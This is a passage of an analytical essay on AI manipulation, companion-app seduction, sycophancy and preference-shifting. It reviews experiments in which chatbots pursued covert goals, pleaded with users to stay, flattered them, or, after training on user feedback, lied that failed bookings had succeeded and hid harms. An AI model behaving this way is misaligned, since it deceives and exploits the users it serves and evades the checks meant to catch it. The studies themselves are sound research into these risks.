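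Whether machines have intentions depends on what the word means. If planning towards a goal is enough, some chatbots have them. In one experiment discussed below, the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply, choosing a tactic and a hidden aim for it to serve. A chess program doesn't want anything, but it would be odd to call it an accident when the program sacrifices its queen to force checkmate. The chatbot's plan could likewise be intentional in this sense even if, as a sceptic may say, it is just more text and nothing inside the machine wants anything.

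If intentions require consciousness or real desires, it is more plausible that chatbots lack them, but much less plausible that manipulation requires that kind of intention. The father would have the same complaint about the shop whether or not its chatbot had an inner life. The argument seems strong only because "intention" can have a less demanding meaning when we discuss manipulation than when we discuss machines.

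Even if both premises were true, it would not follow that a person is always the manipulator. If no one at the shop or the developer wrote the remark about regret or wanted the chatbot to make it, the argument implies that no one manipulated the father, although the same words from a scheming salesman would clearly have been manipulation. The argument does support holding people responsible, since a chatbot cannot refund £300 or pay a fine. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems. This is compatible with saying that the chatbot manipulated the father.

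### Attempts and results

Manipulation can also fail. If the father had bought the cheaper laptop anyway, the chatbot would still have tried to frighten him. Akbulut and colleagues call the harm done by the attempt itself process harm. In their view, manipulation always causes it because it tries to subvert people's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what people believe or do in a way that is bad for them. "Wrong" may be a better word than "harm" for a remark that had no effect, but the distinction is useful because a developer can count attempts before releasing a model, whereas results depend on the people who use it.

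Their evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health. About a third of the participants were a control group and read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal. The model was given either explicit instructions to use manipulative cues or non-explicit instructions, which did not call for the cues and prohibited deception.

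Participants rated their views on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers counted whether people who began neutral or in agreement moved further in the model's direction, and whether people who began opposed changed sides. They then gave participants the chance to agree to an action, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and after that to give up money. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

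| Subject | View measured | Money measure | Results compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Donating part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group | Both versions of the AI changed more views and produced more petition signatures, but not significantly more donations. |
| Finance | How to split £1,000 of imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one | Staking a £1 bonus on the chosen split | Both versions changed more views and led more people to stake money. |
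| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement | With explicit instructions, more people changed sides. With non-explicit ones, the AI was worse than the cards at strengthening views. Neither affected spending significantly. |

The health cards, which claimed to contain reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, so the AI was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. The low figures for health therefore do not necessarily mean that people are more careful about their health than their savings.

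Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or part with money, even though their views strengthened less often. Changes in belief also failed to match changes in action in the British petition experiments.

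Frequent manipulative cues did not reliably predict success. The researchers used another AI model to look for eight kinds of cue in the policy conversations. Explicit instructions more than tripled the share of replies that contained a cue, but made no significant difference to how many people in these conversations changed their views or signed the petition. Explicit instructions did strengthen more people's views on finance and get more people to change sides on health.

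Views shifted less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These correlations are hard to interpret, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting, and that resistance may be why the person's views shift less. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them.

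None of these figures measures how much manipulation itself changes minds. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a person's view may have shifted in response to fair arguments. A model that rarely used the eight cues could have changed minds through honest persuasion, or by selecting facts one-sidedly, which was not one of the cues. Their results do suggest that a company cannot show its chatbot is harmless just by counting cues such as guilt trips, and that people who change their minds have not necessarily been misled.

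### An adviser with a hidden aim

Unlike the DeepMind studies, the experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was built around options that were plainly bad for the participants. Each of the 233 participants discussed three imaginary situations with a version of GPT-4o, for at least ten turns per situation. Some were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others were deciding how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

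Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included a suspiciously cheap one that buyers could only pre-order from the seller's own website, and a low-priced one with a hidden, costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. A neutral version of the AI tried to benefit the user. A manipulative version had a hidden target. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third version had the same target and a list of established psychological tactics.

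| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden target | Hidden target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The fairest measure of the manipulation is the gap between the manipulative and neutral versions of the AI, which was about 33 percentage points for harmful financial choices and 29 for emotional ones. The 61.4% figure for financial choices would overstate the effect on its own, because more than a quarter of financial decisions got worse even with the neutral AI.

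The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That is slightly too strong, because the version without the list was also given personality test results and told to reason about the user's emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities. GPT-4o probably came up with its own tactics. This would fit the DeepMind result that telling a model to use particular cues often adds little once it has a goal.

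Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative versions helpful. Some volunteered that the AI seemed to have an ulterior motive. In the financial situations, 13% said this about the version with only a hidden target and 29% about the version with the tactics. In the emotional situations, under 10% said it about either version. More participants may have been suspicious, because the researchers did not ask about it directly.

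Participants made imaginary decisions for an invented user with an invented budget. People spending their own money might check a seller with no reviews more carefully. But the researchers screened out anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition, so the sample excluded the people a bad adviser might hurt most.

### Labelling the tactics

If manipulation depends on being hidden, exposing it should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 Americans. Each participant asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday matter, and the chatbot secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For instance, it might recommend high-risk decisions to someone who asked about managing money.

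After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. Tags under its replies then showed when it was using emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation at any time.

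People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without the labels, and 3.3 points with them. With the labels, people also agreed less strongly that the chatbot had good intentions (3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 without them). The labels had a smaller effect on whether people planned to act on the advice than on how ethical or well-intentioned they thought the chatbot was.

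This gives some support to the theory of hidden influence. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other fact, and the participants apparently did. They mostly did so quietly, with about 40% of their messages showing no resistance and fewer than 5% challenging the chatbot's motives. In research that Hackenburg and colleagues cited, merely identifying a message as AI-generated had not made it less persuasive, so it seems to matter that these labels exposed a method and a motive.

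The warnings may simply have made people distrust everything the chatbot told them. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a third group who saw mistaken warnings about an honest chatbot. If belief had dropped just as much in that group, it would have meant that the warnings made people more suspicious without improving their judgement. That would harm people who get good advice from chatbots most of the time, because they would be less likely to believe it.

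Knowing what to label is the bigger obstacle. In this experiment the labels came from the chatbot's own plans, which recorded the tactic and the aim before each reply was written. No company with a hidden aim would publish such plans. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. DeepMind checked its own AI judge against human ratings, but this result is still a reason to treat any exact rate of manipulative cues with caution. Disagreement evidently arises in practice as well as among philosophers, since careful readers can label the same sentence differently even when they use the same list of tactics.

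### What European law prohibits

The European Union bans some manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits selling or using systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

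Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act partly avoids the argument about intention by covering systems that have either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Its preamble adds that a company need not have intended the harm. But a defendant could still argue over the word "purposefully" if a technique emerged from training and no one chose it. Financial regulators have faced the same problem, and Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in Britain.

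The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The preamble mentions important adverse effects on health or financial interests, including harm that builds up over time, and it exempts ordinary, lawful advertising. The father's extra £300 would probably not qualify, although the false claim about the stock may well break consumer law. The case would be stronger if the chatbot had talked a family already in debt into buying on credit they could not repay. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The Act refers to groups as well as individuals, but it is debatable whether a million small overpayments amount to significant harm to a group.

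Experiments cannot show directly whether a chatbot crosses this threshold, because causing participants significant harm would be unethical. In the DeepMind studies, participants could lose at most a small bonus. The evidence would have to come from complaints and records of real conversations, which the companies usually hold.

A law could instead ban attempts at manipulation regardless of their results, but inspectors would then have to decide which sentences are manipulative. Smith and colleagues could not reliably agree on that for 100 replies. Requiring serious harm is reasonable for a ban with such large fines. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testing before release should cover attempts as well as outcomes. Counting cues is most useful in this testing, because a developer doesn't have to prove that any parents came to serious harm before correcting a model that frightens them into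 spending more.

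## Seduction by attraction, intimacy and flattery

A chatbot can change what people want by being good company, without frightening or misleading them. Suppose a woman tries a companion app, a chatbot built for friendship or romance, out of curiosity. A month later she pays for a subscription and talks to it every night before bed because she has come to like it, not because anyone gave her an argument for doing so.

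This is seduction, or influence through attraction, which need not be sexual. Unlike persuasion, it can succeed without giving reasons. The app would have persuaded the woman if it had shown her evidence that an evening chat helps people sleep and she had subscribed because of that evidence.

Attraction can itself be a reason to do something, which makes seduction harder to distinguish from persuasion. Enjoying a conversation with an AI companion is a good reason to have another, but a poor reason to trust its views on vaccines or buy the skin cream it recommends. Seduction is easiest to defend when people get what attracted them, and hardest when their enjoyment of the companionship influences unrelated beliefs or choices.

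Seduction also differs from manipulation because it can be open and welcome, as when people go on dates hoping for it. Calling an influence seductive describes what makes it work and is not in itself a criticism. An influence can be both seductive and manipulative, as Ava's probably was. One test of how much her charm contributed is whether Caleb would still have rewritten the security system if he had found her tedious but had learned that Nathan planned to wipe her memory. If so, he was persuaded by the facts rather than seduced.

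### A user who knows it is a program

Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening. He knows it is a program, enjoys it and recommends it to friends. The app has seduced him, since he now wants its company, but no one has deceived him about what it is. On the theory of hidden influence, he has not been manipulated either if he understands what draws him back, though he may not. Klenk could still accuse the company of indifference to the widower's reasons if it tried several conversational styles and kept the one that sold the most subscriptions. But few people know exactly why they like their friends, and if the widower has thought about how he spends his evenings and prefers to spend them this way, his choice deserves some deference.

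His beliefs about the companion may also change. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold, formal and relationship-avoiding to warm and relationship-seeking. The participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, most still thought that AI is not conscious, but belief that it is conscious and has feelings was 4.9 points higher (out of 100) among those who talked to the relationship-seeking versions than among those who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. A single conversation had no such effect.

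In the same experiment, the warm versions of the companion used human-like cues such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They also confided in users and showed an interest in them. Compared with the cold versions, they made people feel better understood (by 10.3 points) and sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points). People also saw them as more of a friend and less of a tool. But the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one, perhaps because people find effusive machines unsettling.

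An AI companion responds to the person attached to it, unlike a favourite singer or a beloved car. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions attract people so strongly because they combine this responsiveness with apparent empathy, validation and a lack of judgement. The feeling of being heard seems to explain much of the comfort they give. This feeling may not last, because participants in the four-week experiment felt less understood over time, whichever version of the AI they used.

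*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that companions are also available at any hour, cost little or nothing and never seem annoyed by frequent contact. A friend would probably object to repeated calls at three in the morning. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with the four-week experiment, because everyone in it had the same daily schedule.

Confiding in an AI may create more attachment than having it remember what one said. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating this model's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it. But memory had little effect on how much they liked the AI. People also thought warm versions were more personalised even when those versions remembered nothing, so warmth may give an impression of personal attention without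 any memory. The topic of conversation had a clearer effect. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than people assigned to discuss politics, and the gap widened over the month.

### A companion that pleads

A companion chatbot might beg a user to stay when he says he is going to bed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and companies that earn money from advertisements and subscriptions have a reason to delay the exit.

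The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none. Companion apps therefore don't inevitably pressure users to stay, although one app is little evidence of what prevents it.

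De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat with a companion built on GPT-4, participants sent a prewritten goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
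| Wishes the user a peaceful day (comparison group) | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user by the arm, in words | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

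The remaining 3% of manipulative replies in the audit ignored the goodbye, and the experiment did not include that tactic. The researchers' headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, applies to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, which meant less than a minute and a half.

In the researchers' analysis, curiosity explained why people stayed to hear "one more thing", and anger accounted for some of the extra messages under all five tactics. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. Two of the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, including one who reassured a pleading companion that it had been "more than enough".

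Most of these replies are therefore manipulation rather than seduction, because they work through the user's manners and irritation, not attraction. Some were aimed at people the app had already seduced. The hint of a secret is closer to seduction, since it makes what the companion offers more attractive. It is also manipulative, because the companion has nothing in particular to say and the hint serves only to keep the user there.

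Companies may also be most likely to keep the hint. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it. Those who read the hint found it more manipulative than others found a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. The needy plea raised that inclination from 46 out of 100 to 70, and the grab by the arm raised it to 74.

A plea may work better on someone who is already attached. De Freitas suggests that a companion in apparent distress makes people want to look after it, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone in need. On this view, guilt had no effect in the experiment because people had known the companion for only fifteen minutes. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but neither is long enough to form much of a relationship,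 and curiosity probably depends less on a relationship than guilt does. Participants also left because the researchers told them to, not because they wanted to sleep. Someone like the widower might resist more, or feel worse about resisting.

### A chatbot that flatters

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It is seductive because people like whoever makes them feel good about themselves. For example, a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister over their mother's care and has not called her since, and it replies that he was protecting his boundaries. The reply may make him feel better but also leave him with a false belief about the quarrel.

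Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

Models can often recognise faults in a user's behaviour that they don't mention to the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' replies to users with their independent judgements of what the users had done. The replies left out between 27.7% (for a Claude model) and 46.3% (for a Llama model) of the critical judgements. For most models the gap widened when the user expressed emotion, so people who are upset are less likely to hear an honest opinion. Making a chatbot kinder may make this worse. *Sweet Talkers* (2026)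 cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warm and empathic were more sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was willing to disagree. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Because the models were assigned at random, the difference in flattery caused the difference in attitude. The verdict mattered more than the tone in related experiments with imaginary conflicts, where it made no difference whether the reply was chatty or machine-like, or whether people thought a human had written it. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person in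 the quarrel. People nevertheless rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

A larger experiment had a more reassuring result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them consulted an AI. The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted it ended up closer together than those who decided without AI. The economists also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to users expecting some flattery, discounting it and learning from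 the rest.

These results are compatible because a flattering adviser could be worse than a frank one and still better than none. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can provide information about investing that the user lacks, but in a family quarrel it gets only one side of the story and can add little beyond an opinion on who is right.

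The two studies' findings also differ on whether people want more flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic. People may like a chatbot that takes their side as long as it isn't obvious, just as they preferred moderate warmth to the maximum. If so, competition will not push companies towards either endless flattery or frankness.

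### Attachment over weeks and months

Attachment is easiest to see when people lose a companion. After Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users wrote online about sadness and longing, and some described their companion as gone. De Freitas reports that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their close friends, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of posts in five online communities, found that people's reactions depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the change could be undone. These reports come from people who were already attached, so they show how strong attachment can be but not how often it develops.

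The four-week experiment gives better evidence about cause. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, a distinction from addiction research. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at parting grew over the month, most in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but over the month they did not reduce loneliness, anxiety or depression, or improve general well-being.

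About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. That figure includes people who used the coldest versions of the AI, so a warm manner cannot explain all of it. The warm manner itself had a smaller effect, adding one such case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version, and one for every 11 when they also discussed emotional matters. A company with ten million users could produce a great many such cases while most of its customers noticed no problem.

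Evidence on longer-term effects is mostly correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship at follow-up, whatever their original reason for using it. People who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of the association.

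This could mean that chatbots displace human company, but it could also mean that people who spend little time with others turn to chatbots. The researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so they could not tell which changed first. Early use did not directly predict later well-being, and the associations were weak. Only 37% of the original participants returned, and those with lower well-being were more likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but they could not know how the others would have answered.

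Users' accounts suggest that loneliness and the use of AI companions may influence each other. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) turned to an AI companion out of loneliness, but confiding in it was a sad reminder that there seemed to be no one else to confide in.

### A partner who never refuses

Critics of sexual and romantic machines worry less about users' attachment to them than about what users learn from them. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, objects to modelling relations with robots on prostitution. In her view, a man who buys sex attends to his own wishes and treats the woman's as irrelevant. A robot has no wishes at all, so the relationship is even more one-sided. Someone who gets used to this may come to want a partner who never refuses, and then find real women's refusals unreasonable.

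Other critics extend the argument to machines that aren't used for sex. In Karlson-Carp's essay *Prosthetic Desirer*, the sex robot stands for a fantasy of someone "infinitely available" who wants only what the user wants. *The Subject of AI* (Black and Johanssen, 2025) mentions earlier work comparing chatbots and care robots to "maternally subservient machines" that exist to meet demands. Because many of these machines have women's names, voices or bodies, feminists see them as repeating an old idea of what women are for.

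Letting the machine refuse would not clearly solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that some users will try to force a sex robot that can refuse, while one that can't may represent women as always willing. A chatbot that ends an abusive conversation avoids some of this difficulty, because it has no body for the user to overpower.

Defenders reply that machines supplement human relationships, or comfort people who have none. David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) was Richardson's main target, expected robots to help people who are lonely or cannot find a partner. Experiments that De Freitas reviews offer some support. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The relief returned each day for a week but did not build up. Another study found that texting a randomly chosen person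 every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, those who talked daily to an AI companion ended up no less lonely, and no worse off socially, than those who played word games.

These trials cast doubt on claims that AI will greatly relieve or greatly worsen loneliness, but they do not test Richardson's claim, because a person could feel less lonely and still become a worse partner. The closest evidence is the experiment on quarrels, in which a few minutes with an AI that took their side left people less willing to make amends with someone they knew. The exchange may have taught them, in a small way, to expect agreement. However, the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, and perhaps few of the conflicts were with a romantic partner.

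Researchers could test Richardson's argument about learning directly by randomly assigning people to a romantic AI companion that sometimes disagrees or declines, or to one that never does, and then observing how they respond when a human partner says no. If the two groups responded alike after several months, her argument would be much weaker. She could still object to what such machines express about women, since that objection doesn't depend on the machines' effects.

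Existing companions also differ from the obedient partner critics describe. They agree with almost everything the user says, but some protest dramatically when the user tries to leave. In one reply that De Freitas quotes, a male character grabs the user's wrist. Users of either sex could learn from this that possessiveness is a normal part of love, which differs from the lesson Richardson feared but may be as bad.

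### What does the chatbot want?

Writers influenced by the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan ask why people are so attracted to a machine that has no desires. One answer is that people try to guess what it wants. For Lacan, people learn what to want partly by wondering what others want from them. He called the imagined authority behind a society's rules and meanings the "big Other". Black and Johanssen argue that ChatGPT can take on this role because it presents itself as ready to answer anything. They also describe a conversation between the journalist Karen Attiah and Liv, a Meta chatbot with the persona of a Black queer woman. Liv admitted giving another user a different background and asked Attiah whether this disgusted her. In their view, Liv had no feelings to hurt, but the exchange invited each side to wonder what the other wanted.

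Users of companion chatbots do wonder what the chatbot wants. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told a chatbot that it seemed "no longer as invested in our relationship". This mystery may be what attracts users, or they may simply be applying ordinary social habits to something that talks. Showing them the instructions behind the chatbot's manner would help test the first explanation, which would be much less plausible if they remained just as attached.

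AI may also attract people because they want relief from having to desire. Karlson-Carp starts from the critic Andrea Long Chu's idea that everyone secretly wishes someone else would do their desiring for them. In an advertisement for an AI assistant, a listless young person can't decide whether to brush their teeth, fold clothes or make breakfast, and the app puts the tasks in order. Karlson-Carp thinks this appeals to people because it spares them the risk and embarrassment of wanting things. Convenience is a simpler explanation, but people who only want convenience would hand over chores and keep the choices they care about, while people seeking relief from desire would also hand over questions such as whom to date or what to do with their lives, especially when their own wishes embarrass them.

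Slavoj Žižek (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, describes AI as a "maternal superego" that protects users and orders them to enjoy. In Freud's theory, the superego is the inner voice that forbids and punishes. Lacan thought that it also commands people to enjoy themselves, which turns pleasure into a duty that no one can fulfill. Žižek thinks users obey this command by always asking one more question. The master, if there is one, is the company or person who controls the algorithm, and he does not believe that anything inside the machine gives the order. Herbert Marcuse had already argued that a society can control people by gratifying them.

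The finding that some people want an AI more while liking it less fits this description, but it fits ordinary craving equally well, and craving requires no command. A command should have effects that craving doesn't, such as a sense of failure in users who don't enjoy the companion or guilt in those who neglect it, and researchers could ask users about both. In the farewell experiment, researchers measured guilt and found that it did not explain why people stayed. This counts slightly against Žižek, but the participants had had only one short chat with the companion, and the experiment was not designed to test his idea.

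Psychoanalytic readings are hard to test, partly because almost any behaviour can be made to fit them. Black and Johanssen interpret people's amazement at ChatGPT as a wish for an all-knowing authority, and attempts to trick it into breaking its rules as a way of willing that authority into existence. If admiration and mockery both confirm the reading, it is unclear what a user could do to count against it. A claim about what hundreds of millions of users want needs stronger support than an interpretation offered in a consulting room. There, an interpretation can reasonably be judged by whether it helps a particular patient make sense of their own experience, because the patient can reject it.

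## Changing the preferences a system is meant to serve

Companies judge recommender systems and chatbots largely by user responses such as clicks, ratings and return visits. These numbers go up when a system gives people more of what they want, but also when it changes people so that they want more of what it offers. A training method that rewards the total therefore rewards both effects in the same way.

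An app could get more clicks by changing what its users like. In an invented example, a video app can show Priya, who likes astronomy, either astronomy or celebrity gossip each day. Astronomy gets 0.6 clicks a day. Gossip gets only 0.2 at first, but after ten days of it her taste shifts and gossip gets 0.9. Over 100 days, astronomy would get 60 clicks. Gossip would get 2 in the first ten days and 81 in the other ninety, for a total of 83. If the app maximises clicks over 100 days, it will show her gossip.

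Whether this is good for Priya depends on whether she judges it before or after her taste changes. Suppose the clicks measure how much she values a day's videos, and that after the change she would value a day of astronomy at only 0.1.

| Taste used to judge all 100 days | Astronomy throughout | Gossip throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 60 | 20 |
| Her changed taste | 10 | 90 |
| Whichever taste she has on the day | 60 | 83 |

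By her original taste, the app has wasted her evenings. By her changed taste, it has done her a favour.

### The formal model

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step to earn rewards. The standard version scores every outcome by one fixed reward function. In the paper's version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the system's actions can change the person's preferences. This version has five components, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

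| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the outside world; sₜ is the state at step t | How many days of gossip the app has shown |
| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states; θₜ is the one at step t | Priya's original taste and her changed taste |
| A | The actions open to the system; aₜ is the one it takes at step t | Showing astronomy or gossip |
| T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ ∣ sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) | The probability of each possible next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action | After the tenth day of gossip, her taste changes |
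| R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | The value of a step, as judged by someone in cognitive state θ | 0.6 for astronomy and 0.2 for gossip by her original taste |

The important component is T, because it makes tomorrow's preferences depend on today's action. The system follows a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and adds up its rewards over a number of steps called the horizon, H. If each step counts according to the person's preferences at the time, the total is

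U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

This is the bottom row of Priya's table, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) in effect maximise it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

The cognitive state θ covers anything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs and moods. An app that got Priya to click by frightening her about an asteroid would also change θ, by giving her a new belief rather than a new taste. The model therefore applies to more than changes in taste.

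We can say that a system influences someone only if we know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with one that does nothing. An incentive to influence exists if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would under inaction. They acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. A video app has to show a user something, and even a blank screen might influence her by sending her to a rival app.

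They also prove a theorem about a simple case with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon creates an incentive to cause the change. In Priya's case, the average reward is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it, and 24 days is long enough. Over 20 days, astronomy would get more clicks, 12 to 11.

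Shortening the horizon would protect Priya, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait earns clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a one-step horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The theorem concerns what would be optimal, but a real app might never find the ten-day push, because it looks like a mistake for the first ten days. The danger depends on whether training finds such strategies and on whether people's preferences change as easily as Priya's.

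### What training on user feedback has produced

An early experiment found that a model trained on user feedback can learn to influence the users who provide that feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval and disapproval from users simulated by language models. When the simulated users rewarded encouragement, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage violence and drug use. A booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

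The therapy chatbot learned to do this even when only 2% of users rewarded it, and it behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. Adding safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, helped little. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it then started talking users out of their trips.

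One of the settings resembled Priya's case. Simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic. Simulated users also have no lasting tastes to change. The experiment is good evidence about the incentive, but it can't show how often today's much larger models act on it.

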